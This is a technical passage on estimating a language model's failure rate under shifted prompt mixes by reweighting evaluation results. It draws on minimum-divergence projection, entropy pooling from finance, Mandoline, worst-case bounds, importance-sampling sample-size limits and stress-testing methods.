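Requiring a particular average can produce a stranger mix than requiring a particular share. Suppose every conversation has a one-in-four chance of ending after each turn, so the average length is 4 turns. In the closest mix with an average of 8 turns, that chance is one in eight. One-turn conversations get a weight of 0.5, but 20-turn conversations get 9.4, and the shift is 0.39 nats, about 30 times as large as the medical one. The logarithm of the weight rises linearly with length, so the longest conversations always gain the most. A developer who expects growth mainly in medium-length conversations should state the share of each length band instead of the average.

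### The algorithm

1. For each test result, record the features φ(xᵢ), and write down the targets t.
2. Start with ξ = 0, which gives every result a weight of 1.
3. Calculate exp(ξ·φ(xᵢ)) for every result, and divide by the average of these values, Z(ξ), to get the weights.
4. Calculate the weighted average of each feature and subtract its target. If the gaps are negligible, go to step 6.
5. Multiply the gaps by the inverse of the weighted covariance matrix of the features, and subtract the result from ξ. If this doesn't lower H, halve the step and try again. Then return to step 3.
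6. Average wᵢLᵢ over all the results to get the failure rate. Report it with the divergence, the largest weight, and the new averages of the features that had no condition.

Step 5 is Newton's method, and halving the step matters for rare categories. In the medical scenario, the first full step takes ξ to 2.02, which would make 7.1% of prompts medical, well past the target. H rises slightly, so the algorithm halves the step, which gives a medical share of 2.7%. The next step gives 3.02%, and the one after that is accurate enough.

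### Adding a second condition

Suppose the developer also expects long conversations to rise from 10% to 20% of the total. In the evaluation set, 40% of the medical prompts and just under 10% of the others come from long conversations. The table shows how the failures split.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Failures | Weight, 3% medical | Weight, 3% medical and 20% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, long | 40 | 9 | 3 | 4.4 |
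| Medical, short | 60 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Other, long | 960 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| Other, short | 8,940 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The failure rate is 0.44% with the medical condition alone, 0.31% with the length condition alone and 0.56% with both. The combined shift is 0.052 nats, less than the 0.058-nat sum of the two separate shifts. Medical conversations tend to be long, so imposing either condition moves the data partway toward meeting the other. Doubling the share of long conversations raises the medical share from 1% to 1.3% without any condition on topic.

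For the same reason, an analyst can't fit the two conditions separately and multiply the weights. That would make 4.0% of the prompts medical and give a failure rate of 0.72%.

The projection also changes the averages of features that had no condition, which is why step 6 includes them. With both conditions, the share of medical prompts that come from long conversations rises from 40% to 59%. This happens because the weight is one factor for medical prompts times another for long conversations, so long conversations gain by the same factor in every topic. If the developer expects the extra long conversations to be about other topics, a third condition can hold the share at 40%. (The feature is 0.6 for long medical prompts, −0.4 for short medical prompts and 0 for the rest, and its target is 0.) The failure rate is then 0.46% instead of 0.56%. An extra condition can move the failure rate in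 either direction, but it can never make the divergence smaller.

### Entropy pooling in finance

Investors faced a similar problem before evaluators did. They wanted a forecast that combined a model of the market with a few opinions about where it was going. The standard method, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman published in 1990, assumes normally distributed returns. *Fully Flexible Views* (Meucci, 2010) drops this assumption with a method called entropy pooling.

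The investor first simulates many market scenarios and prices every security in each one, which can be slow for complex options. Entropy pooling then keeps the scenarios and prices fixed and changes only the probabilities, choosing those with the lowest relative entropy that agree with the investor's opinions, or "views".

If the market model is normal and the only view is about the average of one risk factor, the answer has a closed form. The average of each other factor shifts by its regression slope on that factor times the change in that factor's average, and the variances and correlations stay the same. Stressing one variable therefore also shifts the related ones, just as raising the share of long conversations raised the share of medical prompts.

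Views can also be inequalities. For example, an investor can say that one return will be higher than another on average, or that a median will be above some value. Most of these views are linear in the probabilities, so the dual still has one unknown for each view. The unknown for an inequality has a fixed sign, and it is zero when removing the inequality would leave the probabilities unchanged.

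When a scenario is stated with inequalities, the projection picks the allowed mix closest to the test mix, which can understate the failure rate in a safety evaluation. If a developer says that medical prompts will make up between 2% and 4% of the total, the projection uses 2% and gives a failure rate of 0.32%. At 4%, the rate would be 0.56%. To find the higher rate, the developer has to run the projection at both ends of the range.

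Meucci handles doubt about a view by mixing the old and new probabilities:

(1 − c) × old probability + c × new probability

where c is the confidence in the view. With 60% confidence in the 3% medical scenario, the failure rate is 0.34%, the same as for a scenario with 2.2% medical prompts. When views have different levels of confidence, the method assumes that they overlap. If one view has 10% confidence and another has 30%, both hold with probability 10%, and the second holds alone with probability 20%. For planning, it is probably better to report the 0.44% along with the developer's confidence in the scenario, since the blended figure hides how bad the scenario would be.

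The case study is a trader who holds nine option positions on Microsoft, Yahoo and Google and looks one day ahead. Each position gains when the share price moves a long way in either direction. Meucci expanded about 700 daily observations of 14 risk factors into 100,000 scenarios by adding small random changes. Three analysts then gave their views:

- The gap between the six-month and two-month implied volatilities of Google would fall by at least one standard deviation more than the model expected. (Implied volatility is the size of future price moves that option prices suggest.)
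- The median size of Microsoft's daily price move would be at least as large as the model's 60th percentile.
- The gap between ten-year and two-year interest rates would widen by five basis points, or 0.05 percentage points.

The second view requires only a mild projection. It lowers the total probability of scenarios below the old 60th percentile from 60% to 50%. This multiplies their probabilities by 0.83 and those of the other scenarios by 1.25, a shift of only 0.02 nats. The third view concerns a quantity that does not enter the option prices, so it affects the portfolio only through correlations.

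With the first view alone, the best portfolio changed from one that would profit if the gap between the two Google volatilities widened to one that would profit if it narrowed. A management committee then gave the three views confidences of 20%, 25% and 20%, and left the remaining 35% on the original model. The case study shows that the method can combine very different kinds of opinion, but it doesn't compare the resulting forecast with what happened to the options.

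### Stressing one input of a classifier

*Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) applies the same calculation to a classifier's test set to explain how each input affects the model's predictions and errors. Reweighting uses only real cases. Another common approach is to change the input artificially, for example by adding ten years to everyone's age. This ignores the correlations between inputs and can create people unlike any in the data, such as 25-year-olds with 20 years of work experience.

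Their main theorem gives conditions under which the projection works on a finite test set. It makes two assumptions:

- The target t is an average of the recorded values of φ in which every case has a positive weight. This rules out scenarios that the data cannot reach.
- The covariance matrix of the features is invertible, so no condition duplicates a combination of the others.

There is then exactly one closest distribution, and it has the exponential weights derived above. The features can include the model's prediction and the correct answer as well as the inputs. To change the variance of an input x while keeping its mean m, the analyst uses x and x² as features and sets their targets to m and m² + v, where v is the new variance. To stress the covariance of two inputs, the analyst can add their product as a feature.

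Bachoc and colleagues also prove that the reweighted test set approaches the true projection as the sample grows. The guaranteed rate for the whole distribution is very slow, n^(−1/(p+2)) for p inputs. Their proof also shows that the error in ξ shrinks as 1/√n, which is more relevant to a single number such as a failure rate.

To compare inputs measured in different units, they put every stress on a scale from −1 to 1. A stress of 0 leaves the input's mean unchanged, −1 moves it to the input's 5th percentile, and 1 moves it to the 95th. The ends are extreme. For a normally distributed input, moving the mean to the 95th percentile is a shift of 1.35 nats, about 100 times the shift in the medical scenario.

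Their main experiment used the Adult Income data, which cover about 32,000 people. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model (boosted decision trees) to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then reweighted the remaining 6,400 people to set the mean of each of five numeric inputs, one at a time, to 21 different levels.

In all three models, the error rate was most sensitive to increases in weekly working hours, followed by increases in years of education. Bachoc and colleagues suggest that this is because only some people who work long hours have high incomes. The effects on the predictions themselves were sometimes asymmetrical. Lowering the average age reduced the share of people predicted to have high incomes, but raising it beyond a certain point made little difference, which a single importance score for age would not show.

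The second experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a neural network on 60,000 images and tested it on another 10,000, where it was over 99% accurate. They treated each of the 784 pixels as an input, stressed its brightness up and down, and recorded how often the network predicted each digit. The results showed, for example, that the network relied more on the bottom of a 6 than on the top stroke to recognise it. The calculation took about 9 seconds. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions, took about 7 and 10 hours respectively to produce averages over images of a single digit.

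The method is fast because it reuses the recorded predictions. In a timing test with 10 inputs and a million cases, all 21 stress levels took 86 seconds in total. A developer could stress every recorded feature of an evaluation set to look for those that raise the failure rate most. The experiments show that the method is fast and easy to interpret, but they didn't compare its predicted error rates with errors on new data in which the inputs had really shifted.

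### Fitting the weights to unlabelled inputs

Once inputs from the new mix arrive, the developer can measure the mix instead of stating a scenario. Inputs are often available before anyone has judged the model's outputs on them. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) uses such inputs to estimate a model's accuracy on a target distribution.

Standard importance weighting estimates how much more or less common each possible input has become. This is difficult for text and images because they vary in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the model's errors. In Mandoline, users instead write slicing functions, which are yes/no tests such as whether a review contains the word "not". The weights depend only on the results of these tests.

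The framework sorts the properties of an input into four kinds:

| Property | Does it shift? | Does it affect performance? | Do the slices capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h | Yes | Yes | No |
| a | Yes | No | Not needed |
| b | No | Possibly | Not needed |

Ignoring a and b makes the weights more stable. Chen and colleagues show this with an irrelevant feature that every target example had but few source examples did. As the feature became rarer in the source, the error of ordinary weighting grew until it exceeded the difference between source and target. Mandoline, which ignored the feature, had a relative error of 0.01.

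To fit the weights, Mandoline extends a method called KLIEP. When the slices are accurate, it chooses δ to maximise

E_target[δ·φ(g)] − log E_source[exp(δ·φ(g))]

φ(g) lists the slices and the products of any pairs the user says are related. The first term equals δ·t, where t is the average of φ(g) over the target inputs, so the whole expression is −H. Mandoline's weights are therefore the minimum-divergence projection of the evaluation set, with the measured averages t as the conditions.

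Slicing functions can be wrong, for example when "not" appears in an entirely positive review. For each slice, users can correct for this by giving the probability that an input has the property when the function returns yes and when it returns no. The method then averages over the possible true values.

Chen and colleagues show that the error of the estimate is at most the sum of four parts:

- bias from shifting properties that no slice captures
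- bias from incorrect beliefs about the accuracy of the slices
- error in the fitted weights
- error from measuring performance on a finite evaluation set

More data reduces only the last two. Standard weighting avoids both biases, but the variance of its weights can be infinite.

The first bias can be large in the running example. The model fails on half of the hard medical questions, which make up 20% of medical prompts. Suppose the medical share rises to 3% and the hard share of medical prompts doubles to 40%, but the only slice records whether a prompt is medical. The estimate is 0.44%, but the true failure rate is 0.72%. The theorem's limit on this part of the error is 1.2 percentage points, about four times the actual error of 0.28 points. A stated scenario has the same problem if the developer leaves hard questions out of it.

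One experiment used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, to test a model that classified each face as male or female. The researchers raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30%. The model was 97.5% accurate on sharp images and 91% accurate on blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%.

| Method | Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
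| Mandoline, with one slice for blurry images | 0.16 |
| Classifier that separates source from target images | 0.53 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 |
| Least-squares importance fitting | 1.76 |

The last two methods match features of the images directly, and they did little better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. But the comparison favours Mandoline, because the researchers changed only the blur and gave Mandoline a perfect label for it.

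In a test on toxic online comments, where the shift was in how often comments mentioned eight identity groups, Mandoline's estimate was off by 0.12 percentage points. The classifier-based method was off by only 0.03, so slices are not always an improvement. Language tasks where noisy slices captured only part of a large shift are closer to what a developer would face in practice. On those tasks, Chen and colleagues report that Mandoline's error was as little as half that of the standard methods.

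### From a scenario estimate to a bound

The projection's 0.44% estimates the failure rate for one mix of prompts and doesn't bound the rate across all mixes that fit the scenario. If only the proportions of the three categories can change, a 3% medical share allows failure rates from 0.39%, when all the other prompts are everyday ones, to 0.90%, when they are all about coding. If individual test results can also be reweighted, the same medical share allows a failure rate as high as 100%.

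To get a bound, we can add a shift budget around the scenario. Let Q* be the projection. Every other mix Q that fits the scenario satisfies

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q*) + D(Q*‖P)

The budget splits into two parts because of the identity used to derive the weights. Reaching the medical scenario uses 0.013 of the total 0.023 nats, which leaves 0.01 nats for everything the scenario doesn't specify.

Let ε be the part that is left. The bound is the highest E_Q[L] among all mixes with E_Q[φ] = t and D(Q‖Q*) ≤ ε. Its dual is the one for the worst-case search, with an extra term for the conditions:

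worst-case failure rate = inf over λ > 0 and ν of λ log E_Q*[exp((L + ν·(φ − t))/λ)] + λε

The extra term changes nothing for mixes that fit the scenario, because φ − t averages to zero under each of them. An analyst calculates E_Q* by averaging the recorded results with the weights from the projection. If only the inputs can shift, f(X) replaces L.

The developer may not be certain about the 3% either. Setting ν to zero removes the requirement that the conditions hold exactly and allows any mix within ε of the scenario. The closed forms then apply to yes/no failures, with a starting rate of 0.44% instead of 0.2%. The table shows the bounds for ε = 0.01 nats.

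| What can shift | Medical share stays at 3% | Medical share can change too |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three categories | 0.46% | 0.76% |
| Any test result | 1.5% | 1.7% |

If only the category mix can shift, nearly all the remaining risk is that the medical share rises above 3%, reaching 5.7% in the worst mix. If any test result can gain weight, the exact medical share matters much less, because most of the increase comes from failures becoming more common within each category. A developer might report the first row as "about 0.44%, and up to 0.76% if the forecast of the mix is somewhat wrong".

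Without the scenario, a budget of 0.023 nats around the original mix gives a worst case of about 1.8% if any test result can gain weight. Holding the medical share at 3% lowers the worst case only to 1.5%. A scenario narrows the bound much more when the analyst also has good reason to restrict the shift to recorded features.

### Checking scenario forecasts against outcomes

Banks have used scenarios for decades but rarely check how accurate their scenario forecasts are. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) explains that the scenario in a stress test almost never happens exactly as stated, so there seems to be nothing to compare the forecast with. But some scenario occurs every day, even if it is a mild one. The paper proposes that the bank take the previous day's data, run the analysis for the scenario that then occurred, and compare the forecast with the actual gain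 or loss.

They criticize standard scenario analysis for changing a few risk factors while holding the others fixed, although the factors usually move together, and for giving a single figure with no range of uncertainty. In a simulated market with three factors (oil prices, interest rates and credit spreads), they calculated the seller's one-day gain or loss on an option sold for about $44.

| Scenario | Standard analysis | Credit spread at its expected value | True average |
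|---|---|---|---|
| Oil falls 20%, rates fall 0.3 points | −$70.7 | −$27.0 | −$29.9 |
| Oil unchanged, rates rise 0.3 points | +$3.0 | −$15.4 | −$18.0 |
| Oil falls 20%, rates rise 0.3 points | −$68.5 | −$85.0 | −$88.2 |

In the second scenario, the standard analysis predicts a small gain, but the average result is a substantial loss. Setting the credit spread to its expected value given the other two factors corrects most of the error. The remaining gap of $1 to $3 arises because the option's value is a nonlinear function of the share index, so the average value differs from the value at the average. A projection partly avoids both faults because it lets related features move together and averages over all the recorded cases instead of calculating the result for one typical case.

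Cai and colleagues then tested ranges meant to contain the actual result half the time. When the risk manager assumed too little random variation in the market (10% a year instead of 18%), the ranges contained the result in only 2% to 19% of cases, depending on the scenario. One of their two proposed remedies, adaptive conformal scenario analysis, widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With a typical setting, it raised coverage to between 25% and 69%. The other, kernel scenario analysis, gave coverage of 40% to 53% in most scenarios. They also report, from experiments with S&P 500 options, that standard analysis can substantially understate risk, even for portfolios that look safe in an ordinary stress test.

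Neither remedy is a minimum-divergence projection. The first adjusts the width of a range and works with any forecasting method. The second reweights past data, but it weights each past day by how closely that day resembles today's market and the stated scenario. For a 3% fall in share prices, it gives more weight to days when prices fell by about 3%. A projection constrained to an average fall of 3% would also include days when prices rose. The results are therefore evidence against holding other factors fixed, but they don't show how accurate projections are.

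The adaptive method guarantees the right coverage only on average over the scenarios that occur, so it can still do badly in rare, severe ones. It also needs many outcomes. For a 90% range and a step size of 0.05, it guarantees coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 days, but 12 monthly checks are too few for it to guarantee anything.

An evaluator can still test reweighting by using old data to predict later failure rates. Each month, the developer could measure the actual mix of prompts, reweight the old evaluation set to match, and compare the predicted failure rate with the rate in a sample of newly judged outputs. If medical prompts had risen to 3%, a sample of 5,000 outputs should contain about 22 failures, compared with 10 at the old failure rate. That sample would usually be large enough to show whether the reweighted estimate was more accurate than the old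 rate.

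## What a fixed sample cannot show

Suppose 5% of next year's prompts ask for legal advice, but none of the 10,000 test prompts in the running example did. Reweighting only changes how much each recorded result counts, so it can't estimate the failure rate on legal prompts. If the other 95% of prompts keep their old proportions, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.19%, if the model never fails on legal prompts, to 5.19%, if it always does.

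More generally, let s be the share of the new mix that has no counterpart in the evaluation set, and let q₀ be the reweighted failure rate for the rest. Then

(1 − s)q₀ ≤ q ≤ (1 − s)q₀ + s

More test prompts from the old mix would make q₀ more precise, but the range would still be s wide, because only results on legal prompts can narrow it.

### Prompts and failures that never occurred

Legal prompts might be missing from the sample because P gives them zero probability, for instance if the product didn't offer legal advice when the developer collected the test prompts. The KL divergence of the new mix from P is then infinite. They could also be missing by chance. A kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the old mix has a 37% chance of not appearing among 10,000 test prompts. The true divergence is then finite, but a calculation from the sample still leaves out the missing kind.

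An analyst who knows how common each kind of prompt is in the evaluation data and in the new distribution can quickly check for missing kinds. If each weight is a kind's share of the new distribution divided by its share of the evaluation data, the weights should average about 1 across the evaluation data. If legal prompts make up 5% of the new distribution but are absent from the evaluation data, the weights average 0.95, and the shortfall is the missing share. Many programs rescale the weights to average exactly 1, which hides the shortfall.

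A sample can miss failures even on topics it covers, and this is harder to notice than missing prompts. Suppose 50 of the everyday prompts were about tax and the model answered all of them correctly. The measured failure rate on tax prompts would then be zero under any reweighting. But if the true rate were 2%, the model would have a 36% chance of getting all 50 right. If tax prompts rose to 10% of the mix, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, as much as the original rate itself. A confidence limit can account for this sampling error, which reweighting alone can't do.

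### Averages outside the recorded values

A reweighted average always lies between the smallest and largest recorded values. If the most severe failure in the evaluation set scores 10, the worst-case average severity is at most 10, however large the shift budget. If the longest conversation has 30 turns, no reweighting can produce an average length of 40.

With several features, the averages that reweighting can reach form the convex hull of the recorded points, the smallest convex shape containing them all. A scenario can lie outside the hull even when each of its targets is reachable alone. Suppose an evaluation set has no medical prompts from long conversations. Reweighting can make 60% of the prompts medical, or make 60% come from long conversations, but it can't do both at once, because at least 20% would then have to be medical prompts from long conversations.

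When the target is outside the hull, the projection algorithm never converges, and the values in ξ keep growing. The algorithm does converge for a target just inside the hull's edge, but a few cases receive almost all the weight. This second problem is harder to spot because the output looks like any other estimate.

### The largest shift that n results can represent

With n test results, the most extreme reweighting gives one result a weight of n and the rest zero. Its KL divergence is log n, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 results. Spreading all the weight evenly over k failures gives a divergence of log(n/k), which is 6.2 nats for the 20 failures in the running example.

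*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) also derives the maximum for other divergences. Each divergence is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest when one result has all the weight. The table gives these maximums for 10,000 results.

| Measure | All weight on one result | All weight on the 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n = 9.2 nats | log(n/k) = 6.2 nats |
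| Chi-squared divergence | n − 1 = 9,999 | n/k − 1 = 499 |
| Total variation | 1 − 1/n = 0.9999 | 1 − k/n = 0.998 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1 − 1/√n = 0.99 | 1 − √(k/n) = 0.955 |

(Sanz-Alonso's squared Hellinger distance is twice the one used here.)

A budget at or above the last column gives a worst-case failure rate of 100%. Changes in a few categories are far smaller than this, but the KL divergences of independent features add up, so a detailed description of the inputs can reach the limits quickly. If this year's prompts differ from last year's by 0.1 nats in each of 100 independent features, the total is 10 nats, which is more than 10,000 results can represent. Sanz-Alonso notes that distributions tend to move apart as the number of dimensions grows, though they need not. An analyst who weights by three categories avoids the problem by assuming that the other features don't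 affect the failure rate within a category.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because a few results count for more than the rest. If the outcomes have variance σ² and are unrelated to the weights, the weighted average has variance

σ² × (average of w²) / n = σ²(1 + chi-squared) / n

The reweighted estimate has the same variance as an unweighted average of n/(1 + chi-squared) results, so analysts call that number the effective sample size. When medical prompts rise to 5%, it is 10,000/1.162, or about 8,600.

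For the worst mix within 0.05 nats, the estimated failure rate of 2.9% has a standard error of about 0.64 percentage points. The estimate depends on only 20 failures, and a count of 20 varies by about √20, or 22%, from one sample to the next. The ordinary formula for a proportion, used with the effective sample size of about 7,400, gives a standard error of 0.19 points, which is less than a third as large.

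The formula goes wrong because the weights here are not unrelated to the outcomes. The worst mix puts its large weights exactly on the failures. A more useful figure is the effective number of failures,

(Σ wᵢLᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢLᵢ)²

The effective number of failures is 20 for the worst mix and 15 when medical prompts rise to 5%. The relative standard error of each estimated failure rate is approximately one divided by the square root of that number, so the 0.68% estimate for the medical scenario has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points.

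Sanz-Alonso suggests another effective sample size, n/exp(KL), for cases where the chi-squared divergence is infinite. For the worst mix it is about 9,500. Like the 7,400 figure, it depends only on the weights, so it is misleading for rare failures, and more so because it is larger.

### How many results a shift requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that under certain conditions an estimate needs about exp(D) results, where D is the KL divergence of Q from P. Somewhat more than exp(D) results are sufficient.

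Suppose the analyst has n = exp(D + t) results, with t ≥ 0. The average absolute error of the reweighted estimate of E_Q[L] is then at most

√E_Q[L²] × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_Q(log w > D + t/2))

Now suppose there are too few results, n = exp(D − t). Even the average weight, which should be 1, is then likely to fall short. The chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + Pr_Q(log w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ)

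Both probabilities concern the log-weight of a case drawn from the new mix, Q. The average of this log-weight is D. If the log-weight is rarely far from D, both probabilities are small and exp(D) is close to the sample size actually required. The weights must also be known, and Q can't include cases that P excludes.

In the simplest case, the new mix is a subpopulation of the old one and all its cases have the same weight, exp(D). The last column of the table gives the expected number of test results from that subpopulation.

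| KL divergence | exp(D) | Usable results out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 1.05 | 9,500 |
| 0.7 nats | 2 | 5,000 |
| 2.3 nats | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 nats | 150 | 67 |
| 9.2 nats | 10,000 | 1 |
| 12 nats | 160,000 | 0.06 |

The condition on the log-weights matters, as a variant of an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows. Suppose one kind of prompt goes from one in a million to half of the mix, and the share of every other kind halves. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats, so exp(D) is only about 500. But a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no prompts of the first kind. All the recorded weights are then ½, so after rescaling they all equal 1 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The condition fails in this example because the log-weight is either 13.1 or −0.7, never close to its average of 6.2.

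When failures are rare, an error of 0.1 percentage points may be small in absolute terms but half the failure rate the developer wants to know. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore give a separate result for the relative error. The threshold becomes exp(D_A), where D_A is the KL divergence from P of the new mix restricted to failures. In the running example's worst mix, all failures have the same weight, so exp(D_A) = 1/p = 500, which is the average number of prompts needed to see one failure. For the rise to 5% medical prompts, the threshold is about 610.

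A sample above the threshold may still be too small for an accurate estimate. With 10,000 results, 20 times the threshold, the theorem limits the average relative error to 47%, although the actual error is about half that. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the tightest bounds, so their theorem is more useful for showing that a sample is too small than for choosing a sample size.

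In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) apply this criterion to rare events in random systems with little noise. They find that it gives the same growth rate for the required sample size as the usual variance calculation, but different constants. A standard method samples around the single most likely way for the event to happen. They prove that this method's relative error still grows as the event becomes rarer, unless the sampling also accounts for the shape of the region around that point.

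Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the estimated variance of the result is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough, because it can be small when the sample hasn't yet included the heavily weighted cases that would raise it. They prefer to use the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 1% as a possible threshold. In the running example's worst mix this share is 0.14%, but each failure supplies 5% of the estimated failure rate. For rare failures, it is probably best to also calculate the largest share of the estimate that comes from a single case. Even this check cannot detect cases that the sample missed, like the text that had supplied 99.1% of an estimate in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier.

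### Necessary sample sizes for other divergences

Sanz-Alonso turns the limits for n results into minimum sample sizes. Weights on n results can have a KL divergence of at most log n, so a shift of D nats needs at least about exp(D) results. The minimum is 1 + chi-squared for chi-squared divergence, 1/(1 − TV) for total variation and 1/(1 − H²)² for Hellinger distance.

The precise theorem includes two tolerances, ε and δ. If the sample is smaller than the minimum, there is at least a 50% chance that the average weight exceeds 1 by more than ε, or that the sample's estimate of the divergence is wrong by more than δ. Sanz-Alonso calculated the minimum for a normal distribution whose mean shifts by m standard deviations, with both tolerances set to 0.1.

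| m | KL | Chi-squared, by simulation | Chi-squared, exact | Total variation | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 350 | 430 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | about 1,000 | 6,700 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 217 | about 10,000 | 170,000 | 4 | 11 |

Total variation and Hellinger distance give weak minimums because neither can exceed 1, so their values are nearly the same for a large shift and a very large one. Chi-squared gives the strictest requirement when it is finite.

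The exact column uses the formula for this case, chi-squared = exp(m²) − 1, and isn't from the paper. Sanz-Alonso instead estimated chi-squared from 100 million simulated draws. For m = 3.5, the required sample size based on the simulation is too low by a factor of about 17, because the largest contributions to chi-squared come from draws about seven standard deviations above the average, and 100 million draws will almost certainly include none.

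### Stress scenarios at the edge of the data

Financial stress tests often concern events with few precedents. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2025) keeps the scenario within the convex hull of past data. An analyst chooses a shock to one asset, and the method works out what would happen to the others.

They select the past days on which the shocked asset's return was close to the target, and assume that the stressed returns are a weighted average of the returns on those days. To score a candidate set of stressed returns, they find the weights with the largest product among those that produce it. This product is the empirical likelihood, which is highest when the weights are equal and falls as the weight concentrates on a few days.

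Suppose there are three such days, with bond returns of −1%, 0% and 4%. A scenario of 1%, the plain average, scores highest. For 3%, the best weights are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.78, and the score is 26% of the maximum. A scenario of 4% scores zero, even though bonds returned 4% on one of the days, because an average of 4% requires giving the other two days zero weight. The method can't score 5%, because no weighting of the three returns averages more than 4%.

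The logarithm of the score is proportional to −D(P‖Q), the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, where P weights the selected days equally. D(P‖Q) is infinite if any selected day has zero weight in Q, while D(Q‖P) remains finite. Equal weights always give the highest score, so the most plausible scenario is the average of the selected days, as Sparviero and Viola prove. To produce a range of outcomes, they draw returns around this average from a normal or Student-t distribution, which adds an assumption about the shape of the tails. A third version avoids this assumption by resampling the days closest to the average, but its outcomes vary too little because it keeps drawing the same few days.

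In one test, Sparviero and Viola imposed an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days, modelled on August to October 2022. The median outcome for European shares rose from a 2% gain without the shock to a 12% gain with it, and the 5th percentile fell from −15% to −22%. They consider the results economically coherent, but they don't compare them with actual share prices, which fell in Europe and the US over those three months.

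Converting to daily returns may be part of the problem. A fall of 11% over 58 days averages 0.2% a day, and even the other test, a 30% fall in shares over 63 days, averages under 0.6% a day. The selected days are therefore ordinary ones. The method stays within the data by treating a crash as a long run of mildly bad days, but assets may move together differently in a crash.

### Stretching samples beyond the data

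Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, extrapolates from the recorded cases instead of reweighting them. Large deviations theory implies that when a very unlikely loss occurs, it almost always happens in one of the least unlikely ways. Deo stretches the recorded cases so that large losses become more common but the most likely ways they happen stay the same.

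1. Choose a loss threshold u and a stretch factor s above 1.
2. In each recorded case, multiply the largest risk factor by s. Multiply every other factor zⱼ by s raised to the power log(1 + zⱼ)/log(1 + largest factor), so that smaller factors grow less.
3. Calculate the loss for each stretched case.
4. Keep the cases with losses above u, and treat them as equally likely stress scenarios.

With s = 2, for example, a case with factors of 10 and 2 becomes one with factors of 20 and about 2.7.

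The method needs two assumptions that reweighting doesn't. The joint distribution of the risk factors must follow a regular pattern far into the tail, which limits how fast each factor's tail falls and how the factors depend on each other. The loss must also grow in a regular way as all the factors grow together. Under these assumptions, the method can use n samples to produce scenarios for events with a probability of roughly n^(−s^α), where α describes the heaviest tail. With 1,000 samples, α = 1.2 and s = 1.5, that probability is about 1 in 76,000. Ordinary resampling would need around 76,000 samples to include one such event on average.

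Deo tested the method on simulated losses in a reinsurance network with 10 insured objects and 30 insurers. The threshold was a loss exceeded one time in a thousand, and the training samples had 250 to 1,000 cases. The stretched cases closely matched a reference sample drawn from a million simulations, including in the share of insurers in distress and how concentrated the losses were. A Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, produced no losses above the threshold in 100,000 draws, even though it had the correct distribution for each factor. In a simulated network of 30 banks, with a less extreme threshold, the method also came closer to the reference than the copula or resampling did.

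These simulations show that extrapolation can work when the tail is regular, but they can't show whether a real tail is regular. Deo also aims to generate realistic scenarios rather than to estimate their probability without bias. The method doesn't apply to a language model's failure rate, because the value of a yes/no failure can't grow beyond 1, which violates the second assumption. For graded harm, an evaluator would also need a way to calculate the harm from a stretched prompt that nobody has sent.

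### Moving the test cases

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) also creates new cases. Like the minimum-divergence projection, its method finds the closest distribution whose features have specified averages. But it measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which grows as cases move farther, so the cases change while their weights stay equal.

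If the only condition is a new average for one feature, the solution adds the same amount to every case. For example, raising the average age by ten years makes everyone ten years older. Let λ be the reward for each extra unit of the feature. Each case moves from its original value y to the x that minimises (x − y)² − λx, which is x = y + λ/2, so every case shifts by λ/2.

Brightening the images changed almost 20% of the predictions made by a network that classifies pictures of clothing with 91% accuracy, while darkening them had little effect. On the Adult Income data, changing people's ages or years of education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. Raising the average age increased the share of people predicted to have high incomes until the average was close to 50.

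These figures count changed predictions rather than failures, because a moved case has no true label to check the prediction against. Monteiro and Loubes describe the new cases as plausible, but adding ten years to everyone's age and changing nothing else is the practice that Bachoc and colleagues, including Loubes, criticised for ignoring correlations between inputs. The combined criterion of Blanchet and colleagues also needs new outcomes. With a language model, a developer can at least obtain them by running the model on the altered prompts and judging the outputs.

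### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

If the model never failed during testing, every reweighting gives a failure rate of zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from such a test by measuring each prompt's conditional failure rate f(x), which it calls the elicitation probability. If the model responds once to a prompt with f(x) = 0.001, it will probably pass, but that prompt is riskier than one with f(x) = 0.000001.

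Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest prompts in a much larger set. Let T(N) be the value of f that only 1 in N prompts exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −log T(N) falls as a power of N once N is large. They fit this relationship to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to the larger set.

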